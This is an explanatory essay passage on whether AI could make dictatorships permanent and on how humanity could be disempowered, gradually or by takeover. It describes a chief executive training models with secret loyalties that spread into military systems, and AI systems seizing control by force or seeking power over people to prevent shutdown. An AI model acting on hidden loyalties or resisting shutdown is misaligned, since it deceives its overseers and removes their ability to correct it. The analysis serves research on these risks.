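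Studies that compare countries come closer to measuring how long dictatorships last, but their designs are weaker. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright looked at 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year. Between 2000 and 2017, 37 of them collapsed, and the survivors had on average used significantly more digital repression, which includes censorship and internet shutdowns as well as surveillance. In a passage quoted by Democracy Digest, a blog of the US National Endowment for Democracy, they also report that autocracies using digital repression face a lower risk of protest. The typical dictatorship since 2000 has lasted nearly 25 years, compared with about ten between 1946 and 2000.

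None of this shows that surveillance made the regimes last. A rich and well-organised dictatorship can afford better technology and would probably outlast other regimes even without it. A regime that expects to be in power for decades also has more reason to invest in surveillance. Having the technology also doesn't determine how a government will use it. Daminov, a political scientist at Central European University who compared 83 non-democratic regimes, points out that some technologically advanced autocracies seldom use covert repression, while some much less advanced ones use it heavily.

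Protest movements have become less successful over the same period. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth (2020) tracked campaigns that tried to overthrow a government or win independence. In the 1990s, 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, but after 2010 fewer than 34% did. Chenoweth thinks governments have learned to repress movements more cleverly, but gives more weight to changes in the movements themselves. Average participation at the peak of a campaign fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010, and organisers came to rely too heavily on street demonstrations. The decline also began before governments had today's AI, so AI surveillance can explain at most part of it.

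Citizens can use new technology too. Caplan acknowledges that fax machines and photocopiers helped people in the Soviet bloc to learn about the outside world and organise. An AI model could similarly help a protest movement by translating foreign news, planning logistics or spotting government propaganda. However, the government has an advantage over protesters because it can order companies to hand over their customers' messages. How much AI helps each side will depend a great deal on whether people can still encrypt their conversations and run models on their own computers.

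### Replacing soldiers and officials

Surveillance software may identify a plotter, but somebody still has to make the arrest. Dictators need soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and any of them can refuse orders. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government and reverse Gorbachev's reforms. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

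Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could let a small group seize power because it would replace the people who must now cooperate. Large undertakings have always needed many willing workers. Hadshar notes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. If AI systems could do the work of a government and an army, a few people could run both without persuading anyone else that their actions were acceptable.

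Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. The most open way is for a head of state to have military and government AI systems trained to follow the leader's personal orders, even illegal ones. A drone trained to obey the president would fire on a crowd when ordered to, even if a human general might refuse.

Another way is to build in a secret loyalty by training a system to advance one person's interests while it appears to work normally. An AI company's chief executive could put such a loyalty into a model that helps to build later models, and it could spread until systems with the same loyalty were running inside the armed forces. A group with exclusive access to the most capable AI could also use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack an army's systems. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models they have not released.

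An automated force might not need to be large to seize power. According to 80,000 Hours, in several historical cases a few battalions took power by persuading the rest of the army to stay out. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but that record comes from a time when plotters needed the help of many people, most of whom would have refused.

Replacing soldiers, police and workers with machines would help a dictator keep power as well as take it. Coups and mutinies depend on officers and soldiers who can change sides, and few of them would be left. The ruler would also depend less on workers, whose strikes have brought down other governments. No government has come close to automating its police or army to this degree, and arresting someone in a flat is much harder for a machine than reading their messages.

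### Whether a dictator could trust automated forces

A ruler who replaces generals with AI systems has to trust those systems. One commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who attempt such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems (those with goals their operators did not intend) to seize power for themselves. They would have to give the systems enough power to take over a country, and could not easily use other people to keep the systems in check.

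Other humans would also threaten the dictator. Engineers who maintain the software could secretly program it to obey them, and a foreign government could look for a flaw that gave it control of every drone at once. An army of identical machines might change sides all at once, which human armies rarely do. Some of the risk of a coup would therefore come from people who can alter the code rather than from officers.

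Better alignment techniques would answer much of this objection, because a dictator could then rely on the systems to follow orders. Separate systems could also watch one another, although that would help less if they had similar flaws. If alignment remains poor, the dictator may well lose control, but the population could end up under AI systems that nobody controls, as in the AI takeover argument. The difficulty of trusting automated forces is therefore a good reason to think a human dictatorship is less likely to last, but a much weaker reason to expect things to go well.

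### Succession

A dictatorship with an obedient army still has to survive the dictator's death. Some rulers have tried to extend their lives. 80,000 Hours reports that Kim Il-Sung, the founder of North Korea, received blood transfusions from young people, and that Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. Caplan thinks that if medicine could have kept Stalin and Mao in peak condition, they would probably still be in power.

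AI could get round the problem without a medical breakthrough. A dictator could instruct an AI system to keep pursuing the regime's aims after the dictator's death and give it control of the army, the surveillance network and the state's computers. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) examine this possibility in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, which is about AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. Human institutions change because their members die and new members hold different views, but a computer can store a detailed description of someone's values without losing any of it. The regime could keep many copies in different places, compare them regularly and correct any that had changed.

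An AI would also have to apply its values to situations that their author never imagined. For example, an instruction to protect the party is hard to follow once the party has split in two. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently advanced AI could understand the intention behind the instruction, and that the regime could reset the AI to its original state if its interpretation began to drift. This is plausible if people know how to align the AI, but nobody has yet built one that has kept complicated goals stable for even a decade while running a government.

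Party leaders might also object to an AI successor. They put up with a dictator partly because they hope for influence after the dictator dies. An AI successor would take that hope away, which would give them a strong reason to stop the handover while they still could.

A less ambitious regime could keep human leaders and screen them for loyalty. Caplan expected this to require brain scans or genetic tests, because ordinary surveillance would not expose a sceptic who stayed quiet. Language models may weaken his point, since they can infer private traits from years of seemingly harmless messages, though a careful politician who never wrote down a doubt might still pass the screening. The models would also make mistakes, and a regime that purged loyal officials because of them could create new enemies.

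### What a dictator can know

A regime can't deal with threats it doesn't recognize. Caplan gives the example of Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. In a totalitarian state, warning about a coming disaster can look like disloyalty, so frightened officials keep bad news to themselves, and rulers may become less informed as they become more powerful and more feared.

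Surveillance could help a ruler check what officials report. *How authoritarianism transforms*, a review of research on digital dictatorship, cites work by Seva Gunitsky (2015) on how social media can give autocrats more accurate information about their populations. It also cites Xu Xu (2020), who found that digital surveillance leads to more targeted repression and reduces how much a dictator has to spend to buy support. A government that knows who its opponents are can arrest them and spend less on keeping everyone else loyal.

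Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace (2022) are more sceptical in *Spirals of Delusion*. They argue that machine learning can reinforce an autocrat's mistaken beliefs, because the data come from people who already hide what they think. If everyone praises the government online, a model trained on those posts will learn little about who would join an uprising. Officials could also tamper with the data or the model to hide their failures.

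However, bad information does not always shorten a regime's life. Mao's Great Leap Forward, a programme of forced industrial and agricultural change, caused a famine that killed about 30 million people, yet he stayed in power until he died, sixteen years after the worst of the famine. False beliefs are more dangerous to a dictator when a foreign enemy can exploit them, so how much they matter depends on whether the regime still has strong rivals.

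### Rivals and world government

Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime would be most stable if it ruled the whole world. It would have no richer, freer neighbours to demoralise its leaders, and it could let science and the economy stagnate without anyone overtaking it. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, would be nearly as stable, because each would only have to keep up with other stagnant societies.

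Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the broader concept of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, powerful enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. When an ordinary country is badly governed, people can leave, other countries may invade or overtake it, and reformers can point to somewhere better. Bostrom notes that none of these protections would exist under a bad singleton. He thinks a singleton of some kind is more likely than not to form eventually.

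A dictatorship could gain control of the world by conquest, threats or taking over an institution that others had built. No state has come close. According to 80,000 Hours, the British Empire at its height covered about a quarter of the world's land and population, and about a third of the world's people lived under communist governments in the mid-1980s. If AI systems learned to do AI research themselves, they could give one country a much larger advantage. Each generation of systems would help build the next, and a lead of a few months might grow until rivals could no longer defend themselves.

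Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a breakthrough in AI might allow one state to subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that the first state could keep its monopoly for long enough to do so. He expected a world government to begin democratically, perhaps to deal with environmental problems or other global dangers, but feared that it would later become totalitarian.

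His doubt is reasonable as long as rivals can copy or steal the leading systems. It is less reasonable if AI progress speeds up so much that a copy is out of date by the time it is running, or if the leader uses its advantage to attack rivals' computers. 80,000 Hours lists several developments that could keep power spread out. AI-driven research might not cause runaway acceleration, or the acceleration might soon end and let others catch up. Strong competition could also keep very capable models available to ordinary customers. Bostrom adds that wider use of cryptography may make some kinds of singleton harder to form, particularly those that depend on strong central control.

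A regime might not need to rule the world if it could make itself safe at home. In one scenario from 80,000 Hours, a totalitarian government entrenches itself in a single large country with technology it has bought, copied or stolen. AI might also let it escape the dilemma Caplan describes. If its own AI systems did the research, a closed country would have less need to borrow foreign ideas and could keep its future leaders away from foreigners without falling so far behind. Such a regime could oppress hundreds of millions of people, but the rest of humanity would keep its future. Whether this counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how much of humanity's future was lost.

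### From centuries to forever

Bostrom writes that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution run by advanced AI, and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They reach this conclusion by assuming the third premise is already true, so it isn't evidence of how likely any dictator is to get that far.

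The idea is difficult to support with evidence. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky discusses lock-in as one of the weakest points in his argument that this may be the most important century in history. He calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that it had no in-depth technical report behind it. Finnveden and colleagues later wrote one, which makes the technical side of the case much stronger, but it cannot provide examples because no institution has ever run on the AI systems it describes.

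A regime is likely to last for a very long time only if its yearly risk of falling is extremely low. In the illustrative calculation, a regime with a yearly risk of 0.1% has a 90% chance of lasting a century but only about a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000 years. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about one in ten million. No one could measure a risk that small from a few decades of experience.

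Uncertainty about the risk can nevertheless make a permanent regime more likely than the average risk would suggest. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI reduces a regime's yearly risk of losing power to zero and a 90% chance that the risk stays at 1%. The average risk is 0.9%, and a regime with exactly that risk would have practically no chance of surviving for 10,000 years. The regime in this example would have about a 10% chance, nearly all of it from the case in which the risk is zero. Over very long periods, the fourth premise therefore depends on whether AI could remove the last sources of change, and reducing them to a historically low level would not be enough.

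### How likely it is

Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years, and then last for at least a thousand, at 5%. He also gave estimates that depend on other developments:

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
| --- | ---: |
| No further information | 5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
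| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The number of countries matters far more in this table than genetic technology does. The estimate is 250 times higher for a world with one country than for a world with at least as many as today, while putting genetic screening under government control roughly triples it. If AI could let one country dominate the others without a formal merger, the 0.1% estimate for a world with many countries is probably less reassuring, because those countries might still formally exist.

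80,000 Hours puts the risk over roughly the next century at about 0.3%. It multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone then tries it, and a 5% chance that they succeed. Caplan's 5% over a thousand years would be about 0.5% a century if spread evenly. The similarity means little, because the estimates concern different events and both rest on judgement.

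The second of the three figures looks low. About half the world's countries are autocracies, according to the V-Dem research institute's count, which 80,000 Hours uses, and several dictators have already spent public money trying to live longer. If somebody were certain to try, the total would rise to 1.25%. The third figure matters just as much and is harder to judge. 80,000 Hours set it at 5% partly because it expects citizens and other countries to resist fiercely, so the estimate would be too low if they noticed the danger only after they had lost the means to resist.

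## What it means for humanity to be disempowered

Under a permanent dictatorship, one person decides what happens and almost everyone else has lost any say in the future. Whether humanity has then lost its power, or only most people have, depends on what kind of power is meant and whose.

### Power over others and power to act

Writers on politics use the word "power" in two main ways. The first is power over other people, which the political scientist Robert Dahl described in 1957 as the extent to which A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A prison guard has this kind of power over prisoners. The second is power to act, which is the ability to do or obtain things, whether or not this affects anyone else. A farmer who lives alone with good land and plenty of tools may have power over nobody but can still do a great deal.

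The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes a long dispute over whether power over others is one kind of power to act, namely the ability to impose one's will, or whether it is a mistake to combine the two. In *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, Morriss defends the view that power is an ability. What people can do depends heavily on other people, but Morriss treats this as a fact about society that does not change the concept of power. Someone making an argument about AI does not have to settle the dispute, but does have to use one meaning of power throughout.

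Power over people does not always disempower them. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays in which position. The players have agreed to this, and the coach uses the authority to improve their skills and further their careers.

### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Domination, one of three forms of disempowerment that Bales distinguishes, is illegitimate power over someone. On a view he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, it does not require the powerful party to do anything. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, repeats Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes. The horse is still not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

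Incapacitation is the loss of the power to build a flourishing life, for example because people can no longer get food and shelter, form friendships or do anything they find meaningful. Disenfranchisement is humans' loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, which AI systems make instead. It covers much more than losing the vote, and it comes in degrees.

A population can suffer one of these without the others. Bales imagines a future in which humans govern Earth and live well on it, while AI systems take over the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. The AI systems give humans no orders and leave them enough to flourish, but humans have no say in nearly all of what happens in the galaxy. Bales calls this disenfranchisement, though he accepts that some people would not call it disempowerment.

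### How much people lose, and who loses it

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose their share of influence but may live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms.

Suppose humans now do all the spending in an economy. Over some decades their spending doubles, while the economy grows a hundredfold because AI systems buy and sell from one another. People can then afford twice as much as before, but they direct only 2% of what the economy produces. Their disempowerment is relative, but it would become absolute if AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford food or heating.

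The same distinction applies to culture and government. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative cultural disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better tools than ever for making and sharing traditional art but little influence on the culture of the countries around them. Political disempowerment becomes absolute when people lose basic freedoms, even if they have plenty to eat.

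Neither distinction covers who has gained the power that people lost. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the existing debate often concerns a small group of humans using AI to gain power over everyone else. They argue that much power could also pass to AI systems themselves, in which case even the rich and politically powerful would lose it.

### Five test cases

The table applies these terms to five imaginary cases. In the first four, AI systems do most of the work of government or the economy.

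| Case | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement | Relative or absolute | Who loses power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A benevolent AI ruler treats everyone well | Yes, on Pettit's view | No | Yes | Relative | Everyone |
| Citizens vote, but AI drafts, interprets and enforces the law | If they cannot overrule the AI | Only if they can no longer manage their own affairs | If their votes stop changing anything | Relative at first | All citizens |
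| Prosperous people live on a state income and have no economic role | If the state can stop the income as it pleases | No | Partly, and more so if they lose control of the government | Relative | Most people or everyone |
| A world dictator commands obedient AI | Yes | Depends on the dictator | No, while the dictator lives | Absolute if people lose basic freedoms | Everyone but the dictator |
| A person delegates decisions but can take them back | No | No | No | Neither | Nobody |

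Suppose the benevolent AI keeps everyone healthy, rich and free to spend their days as they like, and nobody can remove it. People can build good lives, so they are not incapacitated, but they clearly no longer shape civilisation. Domination is harder to judge. Bales mentions a view on which power over people is legitimate if the holder uses it to benefit them. On that view, the AI's power is legitimate, like the basketball coach's. For Pettit, power is arbitrary if the people subject to it do not control it, even if its holder treats them kindly. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies this to AI and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions.

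Pettit's view better explains why the AI ruler differs from the coach, whose players can complain, leave the team or get the coach sacked. Luck points out that, on this view, a perfectly good and all-powerful God would also dominate humanity, since people could not overrule or remove God either. Anyone who would welcome such a God must then give up some part of the argument against a friendly AI ruler. This is a better reason to doubt that domination is always bad than to doubt that the AI ruler dominates anyone.

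Citizens can lose power even if they keep the formal right to vote. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that AI systems can already write legislation, interpret contracts and produce opinions like those of a judge. Suppose voters elect a government that promises shorter sentences for theft. If AI systems write that law, apply it as the voters intended and change it again after the next election, they are acting as a very capable civil service, and the citizens have kept their power. But if sentences stay the same because of how the AI interprets many related rules, and nobody can follow its reasoning well enough to object, the election has had no effect on sentencing. Kulveit and colleagues add that officials who tried to check the system might have to rely on more AI.

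People could be incapacitated if they needed an AI's help to understand any rule that applied to them and could not get help they trusted. Kulveit and colleagues treat law that humans cannot understand as part of absolute disempowerment. But automated law could also make people freer. *Digital Domination* (2025) reports an argument by Sparks and Jayaram that rule by automation could reduce domination under the right conditions, including that the system does more than carry out its creators' wishes. A machine that applied published rules consistently would at least protect people from a judge who disliked them, though people would still need some control over the rules and the machine.

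*Reframing AI Loss of Control* recommends always asking who is in control and at what level. If elections stopped mattering in one country, its citizens would have lost control of their government, but humanity would not have lost control of civilisation.

The prosperous people without an economic role are in some ways like today's pensioners, who don't work and live partly on money from the state. Pensioners still have some power because they can vote and share many interests with relatives and neighbours who work. If nobody worked, nobody could strike, and the government would not depend on taxing wages. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state would then have economic leverage over its people. Voters who could still replace a government that threatened to cut their income would have lost little besides economic influence, but if they could not replace it, the government would dominate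 them even while paying them generously.

A world dictator is an awkward case for Bales's terms. The dictator dominates everyone else, and could leave them comfortable or starve them. But humanity has not suffered disenfranchisement, because Bales's definition counts even "the dictatorial whims of a single human" as human influence. Saying that humanity has kept its power would be misleading when eight billion people have lost theirs to one person. It is clearer to describe a permanent dictatorship as most people losing power to a few.

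The classification may change when the dictator dies and the AI systems keep following the dictator's instructions, because no living person then has any influence. Bales allows that humanity might in a sense direct civilisation through a plan that AI systems carried out after humans were gone. By the same reasoning, the dead dictator would still be in charge. The classification would make no difference to the people living under this arrangement, who could not change the arrangement either way.

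### Why it matters whether people can take decisions back

The person who delegates decisions can stop doing so, so she has not lost power in any of these senses, even if an AI system makes most of the choices in her life. Rost gives a similar explanation of why democracies can hand important decisions to unelected bodies such as central banks and constitutional courts. Legislators or voters can monitor such a body, judge its performance and take the power back.

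As long as people can take back the decisions they have delegated to a body, its power depends on their consent. Once they cannot, its power no longer depends on their consent, even if it keeps making the same decisions. People might therefore not notice the change from delegation to disempowerment until they tried to take a decision back.

People who hand decisions to an AI system need the practical ability to take them back, as well as the legal right. Suppose a woman lets an AI system manage her savings. To keep control of them, she has to be able to see what it has done, recognise when it has done badly, cancel the arrangement and manage the money some other way. If the investments are so complicated that only the AI understands them, she can still cancel the contract, but she has no good way to decide whether she should. Rost's test for political institutions is that the people who hold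 an override must have the abilities needed to use it. He also argues that normally separate safeguards start to fail together when an AI is vastly more capable than its overseers. Audits, appeals and shutdown procedures all depend on people understanding what the system is doing.

Sienicki and Sienicki similarly hold that people can keep meaningful influence over a system without supervising every action or understanding every part of it. But they need practical ways to shape its important goals, challenge its decisions and change the arrangements around it. If they lose these, they could still have formal authority but no effective influence.

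The scope of a decision also matters. Someone who puts her house into an irrevocable trust loses control of the house but can still run her own life.

A delegated decision can also go wrong for someone who was free to take it back. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "situational disempowerment" for a person whose beliefs about reality are inaccurate, whose value judgments are not authentically their own, or whose actions do not fit their values. In one example, someone who wants to protect a forest has no time to comment on a plan to clear it, so she asks an AI to do it. If the comment misstates her position, she has suffered situational disempowerment, even though she could have written it herself. Unlike Bales's forms of disempowerment, which concern what people are able to do, this definition concerns what happens on a particular occasion.

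Sharma and colleagues do not count every lost skill as disempowerment. People who use GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars have lost nothing they need to live by their values. This reasoning works for one person, who can ask someone else if the GPS fails. It is less reassuring when a whole society forgets how to do something important, such as judging court cases, because nobody is left who can take the work back from the machines.

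### Influence now and the chance of losing it for good

In their October 2026 analysis of failure modes, Sienicki and Sienicki separate the amount of influence people have from the chance that they will lose it permanently. They write the amount at time t as H(t), on a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). The other quantity is

Q = 1 − P(permanent loss of influence | F)

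Here F is a hazardous process, such as governments handing their courts over to AI, and P is the probability of permanent loss if F occurs. A high Q means people will probably keep their influence or eventually get it back.

People's present influence (H) and their chance of having influence later (Q) can be very different. The people of an occupied country may have almost no influence over their government but a good chance of regaining it, as the French did in 1944. A rich democracy might have firm control of its courts today while it closes its law schools and lets AI systems take over the judges' work. H would still be high, but Q could be falling. Anyone who measured only H would think the democracy was safer than the occupied country.

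Neither number is proof of permanent disempowerment. Under the benevolent AI ruler, for example, people would have an H close to zero from its first day in power, but their disempowerment would be permanent only if they could never replace it.

These quantities help distinguish two questions, but nobody can yet measure them. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no calibrated scale for H and leave open how to account for the distribution of influence among people. A single figure for humanity could therefore be the same whether everyone has a little influence or a dictator has all of it.

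### Whether AI's gain must be humanity's loss

According to one simple argument, whenever one party gains power, another loses it, so if AI systems gain enormous power, others must lose it, and humans will probably be among them. Bales rejects this argument because the meaning of "power" changes halfway through.

One party can dominate only if another is dominated, but a party can gain power to act without taking power from anyone. Bales gives the example of a researcher who becomes rich by developing a cure for cancer. The researcher can then do more, and so can the patients. The takeover argument is about power to act, since it assumes that AI systems will seek whatever helps them reach their goals. A system could gain a great deal of this power without anyone losing power as a result.

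People can also lose power without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. One of its examples is a court swamped with fake evidence that people made with AI. The judges become less able to achieve their goal of finding the truth, even though no AI system has taken over the court.

AI could still gain at humanity's expense in particular circumstances. An AI system might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from shutting it down. Bales observes that this requires capabilities within a "Goldilocks zone". A weaker system could not control people, while a much stronger one would have little use for their work and little to fear from them. He leaves open whether any real system would fall into this zone. Even one that did might do better by paying people than by forcing them,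 because people could fight back with the help of the AI systems they still controlled. Paying people could also give an AI power over them, but they might still live quite well.

An AI system could also harm people without controlling them, by taking resources they need or by making the world harder to live in. How much it took would depend partly on its goals. Bales compares a system that must advise on one share trade within the next minute with one that must make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. The first needs very little, while the second can always use more and might treat even minor human interference as a threat.

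This is why Bales finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment. To take away both people's ability to live well and their influence over civilisation, AI systems would have to be able to seize nearly all important resources despite human resistance. They would also need goals demanding enough to make seizing those resources worthwhile. Less powerful systems might have to bargain with people, and systems with modest goals would have little reason to take so much.

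Bales lists ten claims that matter to the case for radical disempowerment, including that humans will lack enough control over AI systems' goals, that goal-driven systems will outnumber people, and that force will serve those systems better than cooperation. Radical disempowerment could happen even if some of the claims are false, but he considers the existing arguments for them speculative and the matter unsettled. AI has become far more capable since he wrote the paper in 2024, which strengthens the claims about what such systems could do but provides much less evidence about whether they will have unlimited goals.

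Bales's conclusion applies only to AI takeover. He mentions that many systems with modest goals might together use up the resources people need, much as locusts strip a field, but he sets that possibility aside. People might therefore still lose their influence gradually, even if no single AI system became powerful or ambitious enough to take it from them.

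## The argument that people could lose power gradually

The first half of *What failure looks like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, describes how people could lose control of society without a sudden seizure of power. The scenario begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try hundreds of messages and keep the ones that work. If it wanted to help Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, no quick test would show whether it had succeeded. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than prevented ones.

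Machine learning improves a system through trial and error against a measure of success, so Christiano expects it to help organisations most with the goals they can measure. A company could raise its profits by manipulating customers and influencing its regulators. A police force could reduce complaints by hiding its failures and intimidating people who complain. At first people would notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually the problems would become too complicated for people to fix, and people would hand that job to AI systems that also pursued something easy to measure.

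Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would get richer for a while, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether AI systems served the public any worse than corporate lobbyists and corrupt officials had. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

The scenario assumes that developers fail to make AI systems try to do what their operators want. In the comments on his essay, Christiano says developers will probably succeed well enough to avoid a catastrophe. He also says the slow decline might last only about a year before AI systems take control by force, so in his account the decline is mainly the early part of an AI takeover. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if developers learned to align each AI system with its designers' intentions.

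### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on six claims. They also presented it at a machine learning conference, in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

1. Economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way through deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and also because these systems depend on human work and thinking.
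3. If AI replaces that work and thinking, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

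The argument depends on a distinction between explicit and implicit control. People exercise explicit control on purpose, for example when voters remove a government or customers stop buying from a company. They exercise implicit control without deciding to. A government that wants more tax revenue needs healthy workers who can read, so it has a reason to build clinics and schools even if its ministers care nothing for the public. An army of citizens might refuse to fire on a crowd, so a careful ruler avoids giving it a reason to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people underestimate implicit control because they have never seen a society without it.

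Explicit control depends partly on implicit control. People can boycott a company only if they have money to spend elsewhere, and most of them earn it through wages. Belgian workers won a much wider right to vote in 1893 through a general strike, which would have achieved little if employers could have run the mines and factories without them.

The argument requires only that institutions serve people better now than they would if they no longer needed people. This could be true even if institutions serve people poorly today, as polluting factories and corrupt officials may suggest.

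### Whether states serve people because they need them

History gives this idea some support. During the First World War, Britain conscripted millions of men, many of whom could not vote, and in 1918 it extended the vote to almost all men and many women. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that governments raised taxes on the wealthy most when they were sending mass armies to war.

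A state or an employer can need people badly and still treat them terribly. Cotton planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers. The Persian Gulf monarchies rely on millions of migrants, who have far fewer rights than citizens. Workers gain influence when they can withhold something that their employer or government can't easily get elsewhere. AI could therefore weaken even people who still have jobs, because an employer with a good substitute has little reason to give in to their demands.

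Oil-rich states offer a partial test of this argument, since their governments get much of their money without taxing people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as an analogy for states funded by AI revenue. The resource curse is the theory that natural wealth tends to make countries worse governed and sometimes poorer.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. It found some evidence that oil money reduced the pressure for democracy by letting governments keep taxes low and spend generously, and that it helped them afford larger security forces.

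A comparison like this can mislead, because a badly governed country may have few other industries and so depend more on oil. In *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011), Kevin Tsui instead looked at oil discoveries, which depend more on geology. He estimated that discovering 100 billion barrels, roughly as much as Iraq started with, leaves a country almost 20 percentage points below its expected level of democracy thirty years later.

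Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and compared each one with its own past. They found that relying more on oil and minerals did not make countries more dictatorial. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took over foreign oil companies and began to keep more of the profits.

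These studies suggest that income from outside the labour force can help an autocracy survive, particularly when the government controls it directly. They provide weaker evidence that such income destroys established democracies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it remains one.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same analogy, but states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the government spends oil money on free health care, schools and public-sector jobs for citizens. Saudi citizens have very little say in how their country is run, but their position is closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment, which suggests that people can lose influence over a government without becoming destitute.

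Oil is also a milder case than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. A government funded by oil still needs human teachers, nurses, engineers and soldiers, while a government with very capable AI might not. No country has been in that position, so the historical evidence can't show how Norway's institutions would cope.

### The economy

Suppose a furniture company replaces its designers and accountants with AI because a competitor has done so and cut its prices. Other companies do the same, and people who have lost their wages buy fewer beds, while data centre firms buy more equipment every year. The furniture company's AI managers therefore convert the factory from beds to server racks. Nobody has decided that people should have fewer beds, and every company has responded sensibly to its customers.

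Companies could face strong pressure to replace people, because they can copy an AI worker in minutes, while a human takes about two decades to raise and educate. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop investing in human skills before AI has caught up with them. A student who expects AI to do legal work in ten years has little reason to spend several years at law school, and the resulting shortage of young lawyers gives firms another reason to buy AI software.

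Human values could lose influence even before AI replaces people. Sharma and colleagues expect workers to compete first against teams that combine people and AI assistants. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects their human members' values less well, they will still win business from people working alone.

The main objection to this part of the argument is that people can have economic power without earning wages. In an economy with an output of 100, workers might now receive 60 and the owners of companies 40. If AI does all the work and has no right to be paid, the owners receive 100. All the income still goes to humans, but to fewer of them. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, makes this argument and extends it to an economy in which AI systems do earn wages. Developers could copy the systems so cheaply that competition would push the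 systems' wages down to the cost of running them. If the wages stayed high, governments could take more than half of them in tax and give the money to people.

Humanity as a whole would lose economic power only if shareholders lost it too. A commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' paper asked how that could happen, since shareholders would presumably use their dividends to buy what they wanted. A co-author replied that AI rights were likely to matter most. If the law allowed AI systems to own property, they could earn, save and invest for themselves, and the human share of the economy could shrink every year.

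Owners could also lose control of companies they still legally own. Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argues that capital will not protect people who no longer understand or manage it. The co-author observed that shareholders already know little about what their companies do, and that many chief executives don't understand most of it either. The commenter answered that companies still serve their shareholders reasonably well, which is why people are happy to buy shares. That seems right as long as the managers are either human or well aligned. The economic argument on its own is therefore a good case that most people could lose their economic power, but a much weaker one that everybody would.

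Taxes could spread the owners' income more widely, but only if the state continues to serve people whose work it no longer needs.

### Culture

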